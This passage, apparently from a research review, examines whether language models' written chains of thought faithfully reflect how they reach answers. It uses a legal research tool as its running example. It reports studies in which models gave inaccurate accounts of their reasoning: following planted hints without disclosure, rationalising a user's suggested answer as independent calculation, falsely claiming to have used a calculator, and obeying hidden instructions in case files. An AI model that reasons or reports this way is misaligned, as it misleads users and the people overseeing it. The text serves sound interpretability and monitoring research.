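Dhoot and colleagues also tested OLMo-3, an open model, at successive stages of training. After training on example responses, it followed hints most often but also acknowledged them most often. It often derived the right answer, then wrote that it would go along with the planted one. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it followed fewer hints but mentioned them less. It tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own insight.

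### Can reasoning be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a large network, so any short account in words must leave things out. A chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe real steps towards the answer.

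The researchers first ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the relevant chains of thought counted as unfaithful. They then checked the same chains in other ways, including replacing the reasoning with three dots. This often changed the answer, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and hint. The written reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

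They also measured a hint's direct and indirect effects on the answer. To measure the direct effect, they put the hint in the question but supplied the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but supplied the reasoning the model had written with it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 20 per cent with neither the hint nor the reasoning written with it. If adding only the hint raises this to 45 per cent, the direct effect is 25 points. If using only the reasoning written with the hint raises it to 50 per cent, the indirect effect is 30 points. In the experiments with a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models, so the opinion still influenced the answer through reasoning that didn't mention the professor.

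For a legal report, this might mean that a partner's view led the model to write at length about *Hale* and briefly about *Dunmore*, and that this text then produced the conclusion. The stated reasons would be real causes, but the lawyer still wouldn't know why *Hale* got so much attention. Zaman and Srivastava have a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is always post-hoc rationalisation, but their results don't show that it is complete in the sense Barez and colleagues require. Barez and colleagues answer that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous, which doesn't address the difference between incomplete reasoning and rationalisation.

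Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. If *n* sampled responses follow the hint and *c* of them mention it, that chance is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentioned it reached about 90 per cent for one model at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the model had merely compressed its explanation. But the chance rises with *k* whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If 4 of 16 responses mention it, a lawyer who reads one of them has a 25 per cent chance of seeing a mention, and a lawyer who reads four has a 73 per cent chance. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge this concern and note that the chance hardly rose for hints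 hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. That suggests the type of hint matters, but it doesn't help a lawyer who reads only one response.

Their automatic judge was also poor at detecting mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent. They repeated the tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

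### When the model has to write its reasoning down

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it is unfaithful in the hint tests, particularly when the task requires written reasoning. A model can copy an answer from a tag without writing anything about it. But if it must first work out the hint and can't do so internally, some of that work must appear in the text. Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument that year and found support for it in tests of Gemini models.

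Dhoot and colleagues repeated Emmons and colleagues' test on their own, wider set of models. The hint was a calculation whose result indicated the wrong option, rather than a plain answer. For most models, the rate of following the hint without disclosing it dropped close to the chance level. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but disclosed nearly all of them in its reasoning. The models may have been unable to use the hint without writing out the calculation, or they may have been less willing to follow it once they had written it out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

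Models also differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. Most of the 11 needed a chain of thought to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely needed one. A task that forces one model to show its work may therefore not force its successor to do so. Still, the models usually mentioned the more elaborate hints even when they could have solved them without a chain of thought. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that different training could remove it.

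This is a good argument for reading the reasoning when a conclusion depends on several steps, such as working out when the thirty days for the bakery's landlord ended. Reading it protects much less against a cue like "I act for the tenant", because identifying the answer that lawyer would like takes no calculation.

### How much depends on the classifier

The measured acknowledgement rate also depends on what counts as mentioning the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised it to 82.6 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the answer depended on the hint gave a rate of 69.7 per cent.

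The panel and Sonnet differed most on the professor's opinion, at 97.3 per cent with the panel and 53.9 per cent with Sonnet. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified many of them as not showing that the answer depended on his view. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 under the panel and seventh under Sonnet.

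A percentage for a single model therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and which classifier produced it, and rates from different studies can't be ranked together. Comparisons within a study are safer, such as R1's 59 per cent against V3's 7 per cent. It is also safe to conclude that a cue can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning. Even the most generous of Young's classifiers found no acknowledgement of the hint in 1,791 cases. Some of those answers probably changed by chance, but it is unlikely that all of them did. The hint test can't establish that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

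### Hints in a legal question

Lawyers often put cues into their questions, usually without meaning to. The table lists some cues the bakery's lawyer might include, each with the most similar planted hint.

| Cue in the legal question | Nearest planted hint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The partner thinks the email was valid notice." | A professor's opinion | Acknowledged in 53.9% of switched answers (Young, Sonnet classifier) |
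| "Last week you told us the notice was valid." | An earlier answer attributed to the model | Acknowledged in 35.5% (Young, Sonnet classifier) |
| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The same challenge | Acknowledged in close to 0% (Chua and Evans) |

These percentages come from multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so they are not estimates for legal research. A partner's view is also evidence about the law, so a tool may be right to give it some weight, but the lawyer would want to know that it had done so.

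*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested cues more like the client's side or a preferred conclusion. The questions covered topics such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and the cue was a user's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. The model received the preference either in the user's message or from a tool, as a research agent would receive a client's file. The preference came either as a plain summary or as raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

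Gema and colleagues looked at answers that matched the preference and measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. Merely mentioning the preference didn't count. For all 15 open-weight models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. It was also lower for raw material than for a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between user and tool.

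Chance may explain part of this gap. Each question had two sides, so some answers would have matched the preference without being influenced by it, and such matches would be more common if the models paid less attention to material from tools. The result still suggests that a partner's opinion in an email on the file may influence a legal report while leaving less trace in the reasoning than if it were typed into the question.

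A legal version of the experiment could use the bakery's question in three forms, with the lawyer acting for the tenant, for the landlord, or for neither. The tool's conclusion on a disputed point can vary from run to run, so researchers would need to run each form many times. Suppose the tool found the notice valid in 12 of 20 neutral runs, 18 of 20 for the tenant, and 5 of 20 for the landlord. The lawyer's side would clearly have affected the conclusions, although nobody could tell which individual answers it had changed.

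The researchers would then have to decide what counts as acknowledgement. A useful acknowledgement would state that the report takes the tenant's side on a point that could go either way. A line in the background section stating that the lawyer acts for the tenant would not be enough, because it only repeats what was in the question. A one-sided report would suit the lawyer if she had asked for the tenant's best argument, but it could badly mislead her if she took it for a neutral view of the law.

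## Experiments that read the model's internal states

Hint experiments can only detect influences that researchers think to test. For example, someone has to resubmit the bakery's question with "I act for the landlord" to learn whether the client's side affected the answer. Other researchers have studied when a model arrives at its answer and what happens inside the network before it does. They have stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it answer, trained a small classifier to predict the model's eventual answer from its internal states, and traced which parts of the network produced a particular word.

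### Stopping the model early

Early stopping needs no access to the network's internals. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model write a chain of thought, usually three to six sentences long, for questions from eight multiple-choice tests. They then deleted everything after the first sentence and made the model answer, and repeated this for the second sentence, the third, and so on.

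Suppose the chain of thought on the bakery's question has one sentence each on the statute, *Hale*, *Dunmore* and the lease. If the model answers "valid" when the chain is cut after the first sentence and at every later cut, the sentence on *Dunmore* made no difference to the conclusion. If it answers "invalid" until it has written about *Hale*, that sentence mattered.

The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. When they changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model then calculated 6 per cent and chose the option of 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2, so it was clearly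 using its own text. The two tests ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order.

Two other experiments tested whether the reasoning text might help the model without explaining its answer. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from extra computing time. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its wording probably did not encode hidden useful information.

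Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. For this comparison, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought:

$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{questions with the same answer both ways}}{\text{all questions}}$$

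*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objects that this formula uses a model's reliance on its reasoning as a proxy for how faithful that reasoning is. A model that has learned the law on electronic records will say that an email can be "writing" whether or not it reasons first. The formula then rates its reasoning as less faithful, even if that reasoning describes exactly how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. They also had no independent way to observe the model's internal process and check their measures against it.

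### Reading the answer with a probe

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These numbers are the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read information from them. Researchers can train a probe to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They run the model on many questions, record its internal states and final answers, train the probe to predict the answers from the states, and test it on new questions.

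In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes to predict a model's answer from its internal state just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question and scored the probes by how reliably they ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every probe scored about 0.99 or higher on whether a statement contains an anachronism and whether a social act is acceptable. Scores on logical deduction were 0.69 to 0.88. Most of the models were also considerably more accurate on the deduction questions when they wrote out their reasoning, which suggests that they worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

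A probe might predict the answer by detecting something that merely accompanies it. If a tool usually favours tenants, a probe could predict "valid" quite well by detecting the word "tenant". Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the internal states in the direction the probe had found while the model was writing. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. When pushed towards "yes" on a question about sports, one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its new answer.

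That is fairly good evidence that the probes had found something that affects the answer. It is weaker evidence about the models in current legal tools, because Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, and neither kind of push changed many of its answers.

The text of a chain of thought can also override an answer that a probe could read before the model started reasoning. When the researchers replaced some chains of thought with misleading ones, every model changed more than half its answers on the anachronism questions, where the probes had been nearly perfect.

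### Tracing an answer through the network

A probe can reveal which answer a model will give, but not how the model reached it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The units of a neural network are hard to interpret because each one usually contributes to many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

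For a given prompt, researchers calculate which features are active and how strongly each one affects the others and the next word. They then remove the minor connections and group related features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the likely steps from prompt to output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

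The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one of the two parallel paths combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used something like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. The researchers found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model later claimed to have carried the 1.

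Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to add and learn to explain addition in different ways. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shapes how it adds, without anyone describing the method. The same could easily be true of law, because judgments and legal memoranda are full of sentences that distinguish one case from another. A model can learn to write a good sentence about *Dunmore* from these, whether or not it weighs cases by distinguishing them.

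### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A second example is closer to a lawyer's worry, because the user's own view shaped the model's reasoning. The user asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user also said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The attribution graph showed that 0.8 came from the suggested answer, 4. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 to get the cosine it needed, then presented the result as a calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model produced reasoning that led to the new one.

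Two other cases provide a comparison. With no suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did take the square root of 64. A suggested answer didn't change the result on this problem, although the model sometimes second-guessed itself before reaching it.

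The cosine of 23,423 (in radians) is about 0.755, so anyone with a calculator could have found the error, but not the reason for it. Similarly, if a partner writes that the landlord's thirty days ran out on 4 March, a legal tool might work backwards from that date and report that the landlord received the email on 2 February. The lawyer can check the date on the email, but she has no comparable way to check an invented judgment, such as how much weight *Dunmore* deserves.

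Barez and colleagues point out that hint experiments can show the influence of a suggested answer, but a hidden shortcut like the one in the sum can be detected only by examining the model's internal states.

Attribution graphs are far from a general audit method. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of the computation. The method also doesn't trace why the model attends to one part of the prompt over another, so it could not explain why the model used the suggested answer in the first place. In each of these examples, the researchers already had a good guess about what they would find. A graph explains one output word and usually takes an hour or two to understand. Nobody could analyze every word of a legal report this way, though an expert might try it on a single decisive word, such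 as "valid".

### How far the text lags behind the answer

Probes and forced answers are easier to use on a large scale. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied both to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and, according to the researchers, mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

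At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe read the internal states. Unlike a simple probe, which sees one word's numbers at a time, it can draw on all the text so far and learn which parts matter most.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose A, B, C or D at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for, or gave no prediction if the text didn't reveal one.

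The attention probe predicted R1's answer on MMLU with 88 per cent accuracy, averaged over all positions in the text. A simple probe reached 32 per cent. To check that the attention probe wasn't solving the questions itself, the researchers trained another on randomly shuffled answers, and that probe did no better than chance.

On MMLU, both the probe and forced answering were often right from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could identify an option. In one case, R1 had to explain what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted option B with over 90 per cent confidence before the model had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because it reads like deliberation but doesn't show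 that the model is already confident.

Their measure of performativity compares how fast the methods improve. They divide each chain of thought into twenty equal stretches, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and average the difference between the slopes:

$$\text{performativity} = |\Delta\text{Probe} - \Delta\text{Monitor}|$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 75 to 95 per cent over the whole chain, and the monitor's from 15 to 95. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and performativity is the difference between them, 0.6. In this case, the reader learns a lot from the text while the model's internal answer barely changes. If both accuracies rise from 30 to 90 per cent, performativity is zero.

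| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the easy test (MMLU) and the hard one (GPQA) is large for R1 but only about a factor of two for GPT-OSS, so the text can still lag behind the model's internal state on hard questions. The probe was trained on MMLU questions and was less accurate on GPQA, which could have distorted the comparison, but forced answering, which needs no training, gave the same pattern.

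The measure compares slopes, not levels, so a probe that stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also give a performativity of zero. R1's 0.012 therefore means that the text and the internal answer developed at about the same pace. The text may still have left out some of what the model had worked out.

High values also need careful interpretation. The researchers told the monitor to make no prediction when in doubt and to treat going through the options as neutral. A conscientious lawyer who forms a first impression, doesn't state it, and checks every alternative before committing would also score as performative, so the test can't distinguish her from someone who only pretends to check them.

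Stopping the model early helps to show how much of its written reasoning it needs to reach the answer. When the researchers ended R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, they cut the text by 68 per cent on MMLU and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for getting the answer right, although it mattered in a few cases.

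How easy a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also probed four smaller models trained on R1's output, and their answers on MMLU were generally harder to read from their internal states early in the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had found a similar effect of model size three years earlier.

### Does backtracking mean real doubt?

Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait" or "let me reconsider". A lawyer who reads this in a displayed chain of thought might take it as a sign that the model was honestly weighing the point.

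Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then compared the responses in which the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout with the rest. For R1 on MMLU, the confident responses had 2.0 such turning points per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. The researchers conclude that turning points usually reflect real changes in the model's belief. Their summary says that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts, but a twofold difference doesn't support that.

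One of their examples, a question about the programming language Python, does fit the stronger claim. R1's confidence was 90 per cent in an answer that was right for version 2. R1 then identified the question as being about version 3, and its text and the probe's reading changed at about the same time.

Across many responses, the timing was much less consistent. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the turning points in the written reasoning seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the length of the window. A lawyer who reads "but *Dunmore* may point the other way" in a tool's reasoning has some reason to think the model was unsure, but she can't tell whether *Dunmore* was the cause.

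### Reasoning that continues after commitment

Two further studies examine commitment, the point after which the answer decoded from the model no longer changes. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven reasoning tests. At each step they converted the model's internal state directly into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer immediately, and counted it as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30 per cent. They then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text.

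A model's internal commitment to an answer and its written answer matched on 61.9 per cent of steps on average. For example, if a model commits at the second of five steps and writes its answer at the fifth, the two match at the first step, when neither has happened, and at the fifth, when both have, so the score is 40 per cent.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0 per cent of them, the text continued while the internal signal hardly changed. Cutting the reasoning at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps with other text made almost no difference. Together, these results are good evidence that many of the steps contributed little to the answer.

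The 61.9 per cent is harder to interpret. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it would not detect a model that commits early to a wrong one, which is the case a lawyer would most like to catch. The figure is also an average of widely varying results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the match ranged from 13 per cent for one model to 92 per cent for another.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced models to answer mathematics, logic and science questions after every sentence of their reasoning. In most chains of thought from a smaller GPT-OSS model, a single sentence produced by far the largest jump in confidence. On mathematics problems, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The jump came after 13 to 23 per cent of the text for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent for GPT-OSS.

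To test whether the rest mattered, they changed some of the numbers in the reasoning by small amounts:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before commitment | Answer survives changes after commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changes made before the model committed to an answer did far more damage than later ones. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the model still had its intact early reasoning when the researchers changed the later part, but had only the damaged early part when they changed that. When half of the later numbers were wrong, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so that text still affected the model's answers to some extent. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later reasoning as useless. It might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, and their test measures neither.

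Hedging was also common after a model had committed to an answer. This fits poorly with the idea that hedges reveal real doubt, and it is another reason for a lawyer not to rely on them.

### Do hard questions make the text more informative?

Boppana and colleagues found that performativity depends on difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. The choice of questions probably explains part of this apparent disagreement. Scalena and colleagues left out every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the easy questions on which performativity in R1 was greatest. On the remaining questions, models went through more provisional answers in longer chains of thought, as one would expect if hard problems make them use more of the text.

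Li and colleagues found that, across 35 combinations of model and test, the text tended to match the internal answer less well where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). Much of this correlation comes from one planning test, ProsQA, and it was no longer statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of raw values. Still, this suggests that a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's accuracy and yet be a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

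The evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning often has little effect on its answer when the model can answer from memory. If the model has to combine several steps, at least some of the written reasoning usually affects the answer, but how much varies with the model and the task.

### Settled doctrine and multi-step application

Lawyers often divide legal reasoning into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for testing language models, partly follows this scheme. Stating a well-known rule is mostly recall, while applying it requires inference from the facts, such as working out which state a company's principal place of business is in.

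The bakery's question contains both. The rule that electronic records can count as writing probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model may have an answer ready before it starts writing. The displayed analysis of the statute could then restate settled law competently without having influenced the result. It is harder to determine whether the bakery met clause 14, because the model has to combine the date of the email, the delivery rule in clause 22 and the way these parties usually gave notice. The displayed reasoning on that point is more likely to have shaped the conclusion.

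This is an inference about law from results on science and general-knowledge questions. MMLU includes several law subjects, but Boppana and colleagues report only combined results for all 57 subjects. Lanham and colleagues and Li and colleagues used versions of the same test, and they also give no separate figures for law in their main results. Those figures might differ from the rest of MMLU, because its professional law questions are largely bar-exam problems with long fact patterns, which require applying the law as much as recalling it.

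Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice test, a research tool retrieves documents as it works, and a case it finds halfway through can give it information that no early answer could have included. It may also settle different issues at different times, or conclude that the law is unclear. Scalena and colleagues didn't test models that use tools, and they caution that such tasks may have no single point at which the model commits to an answer.

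Most legal vendors couldn't currently run these experiments on their own products, because a probe requires access to the model's internal states and stopping the reasoning partway requires the raw chain of thought. The model makers could run them, and so could a vendor with its own model, such as Thomson Reuters. Such a vendor could write a few hundred invented disputes in which a notice is clearly either valid or invalid, force an answer after each authority the model discusses, and publish how often the conclusion was already fixed before the model got to the second case.

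## Replacing the legal authority to see whether the verdict changes

Most experiments on internal states have used science and general-knowledge questions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, decoded models' answers to legal questions and added a simpler test. They kept the facts of a case the same, replaced the legal authority the model had to apply, and checked whether the verdict changed. (Other tests, such as one in *JPO* (2026), edit a decisive fact and leave the law alone.)

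Sadhu and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model first decides whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then judges the same facts under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A typical model would restate the article in its first sentence both times but find a violation only of Article 8, which counts as a changed verdict. If it found a violation both times, the choice of article would have made no difference to the verdict, even though each answer named a different article.

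### The four sets of questions

The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of legal question:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Original authority | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Did the state violate this article? | Article 8 | Article 3 |
| US Supreme Court | Is this the main subject of the opinion? | Criminal procedure | Economic activity |
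| CaseHOLD | Which of five holdings belongs to the cited case? | The real name of the case | *Doe v. Roe* |
| ContractNLI | Does the agreement contain this obligation? | Notice of compelled disclosure | No solicitation |

The first three come from *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for software that processes legal English. The fourth, *ContractNLI* (2021), checks the same fixed list of statements against many non-disclosure agreements. According to Hazy Research's *contract_nli_Notice on compelled disclosure*, the first obligation in the table requires the recipient of confidential information to notify the other party if the law forces them to disclose it.

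"Authority" is a loose word for some of these. A Supreme Court opinion doesn't rest on the subject heading "criminal procedure" the way a judgment rests on a statute, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that calling the heading an authority is the least literal use of the term.

Each model judged 30 cases for each pair of authorities, and in half of them the correct answer under the original authority was yes. CaseHOLD, which is multiple choice, also had 30 cases. Each model was instructed to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on, and end with a verdict in a fixed form. Five of the models also judged cases for a second pair of authorities for each court, such as Article 6 (fair trial) against Article 14 (discrimination).

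### Following the verdict sentence by sentence

The researchers also examined when each model's verdict became fixed by decoding next-word probabilities from its internal state at the end of every sentence of reasoning. Li and colleagues had used the same method and, after comparing it with two others, concluded that it was a conservative way to detect when an answer is fixed.

For the Supreme Court and ContractNLI questions, Sadhu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". For CaseHOLD, they compared the probabilities of the five option numbers. The European verdicts, "violation" and "no violation", are too long to read off as a single word, so they took the 200 most likely next words and counted how many pointed to each verdict. They then adjusted the counts, because about 80 per cent of the counted words normally pointed to "no violation" regardless of which case was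 being decided.

Let $s_i(c)$ be the score of verdict $c$ after sentence $i$. The decoded label $\ell_i$ is the verdict with the highest score, provided that this score is above zero and at least 1.5 times the second-highest:

$$\frac{s_i(\text{highest})}{s_i(\text{second})} \geq 1.5$$

If the second score is zero, any positive score is enough. If neither condition holds, the sentence gets no label. The commitment step $t^*$ is the first sentence from which the label stays the same until the last sentence, $n$:

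$$t^* = \min\{\, i : \ell_j = \ell_n \text{ for every } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n \,\}$$

If the last sentence has no label, the case has no commitment step and the researchers leave it out of the timing results. An invented chain of five sentences shows how the rule works:

| Sentence | Score for yes | Score for no | Higher score divided by lower | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | None |
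| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.25 | None |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.0 | Yes |

The model commits at sentence 4. It leaned clearly towards yes at sentence 2, but the near-tie at sentence 3 broke the run.

The idea comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026). They asked a small model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and found that its preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before it wrote its verdict. They counted the model as committed only when one answer was at least about 7.4 times as likely as the other, a split of 88 to 12. Sadhu and colleagues use a ratio of 1.5, which is a split of only 60 to 40 when there are two possible answers, so they can count a fairly weak lean as commitment if it lasts.

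The timing of the commitment step is even less precise for the European cases. When Sadhu and colleagues rescored one model's reasoning without the adjustment for "no violation", the step moved in 8 of 30 cases.

### How often the verdict changed

The models named the authority they were asked about in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs, but the question contained the name and the instructions required them to name an authority. Replacing the authority changed their verdicts much less often. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did, using the first pair for each court.

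| Model | European Court | Supreme Court | CaseHOLD | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 30.0 | 5.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.6 | 16.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 60.0 | 8.3 | 43.3 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3 | 70.0 | 8.3 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0 | 76.7 | not tested | not tested |

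On the second pair of authorities, the rates were 46.4 to 65.5 per cent for the European Court and 33.3 to 56.7 per cent for the Supreme Court.

Some verdicts would change after any alteration to the question, even one unrelated to law. To measure this, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning. The five models they tested changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of their verdicts, which was 36 to 46 per cent of each model's rate when the article itself changed. The article therefore seems to matter more than the wording, but the effect of wording is still large for a tool that lawyers might consult on a close question.

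With only 30 cases, these rates are imprecise. Qwen3-14B gave a usable verdict under both articles in 29 European cases, and the verdict changed in 9 of them (31.0 per cent). To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 29 results at random from these 29, allowing repeats, and calculated the share that changed. They did this 1,000 times, and the middle 95 per cent of the shares ran from 13.8 to 48.3 per cent.

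The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about one case in seven to nearly half. The same model's rate for rewording was 13.8 per cent, exactly the lower end of this range, so for this model the experiment barely distinguishes the effect of a new article from that of rewording.

Differences between models are even less certain. Of the 15 possible comparisons between six models on the first European pair, only two were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither was after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking in the table isn't a reliable basis for choosing a model.

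In a separate test, the models usually followed a false instruction hidden in the case facts, so text in a client's file could influence the verdict regardless of which authority was cited in the reasoning.

### When the verdict ought to change

An unchanged verdict can come from a model that applied each article carefully. If guards beat a prisoner and also read his letters, the state may have violated both articles, and if they did neither, it may have violated neither. The headline rates mix such cases with ones where the verdicts should differ.

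Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison using only cases where the two questions have different correct answers, so a model that gets both right must change its verdict every time. The five general-purpose models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changed their verdicts in 21.4 to 53.3 per cent of these European cases and 33.3 to 66.7 per cent of the Supreme Court ones. On ContractNLI, 12 of the 30 agreements contained one obligation but not the other, and on those 12 the rates for six models rose to between 50.0 and 66.7 per cent.

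These figures are all well below 100 per cent, but an unchanged verdict does not always mean that the model ignored the authority. In this subset, it means that exactly one of the two answers was wrong. The model may not have used Article 3 at all, or it may have applied Article 3 and wrongly concluded that reading medical letters is inhuman treatment. In the second case, it used the authority but made a legal mistake.

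The published accuracy rates make it possible to estimate how much of the shortfall ordinary mistakes could explain. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, and its mistakes on the two authorities are unrelated. Its verdict will change when both answers are right and also when both are wrong, so the expected rate is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

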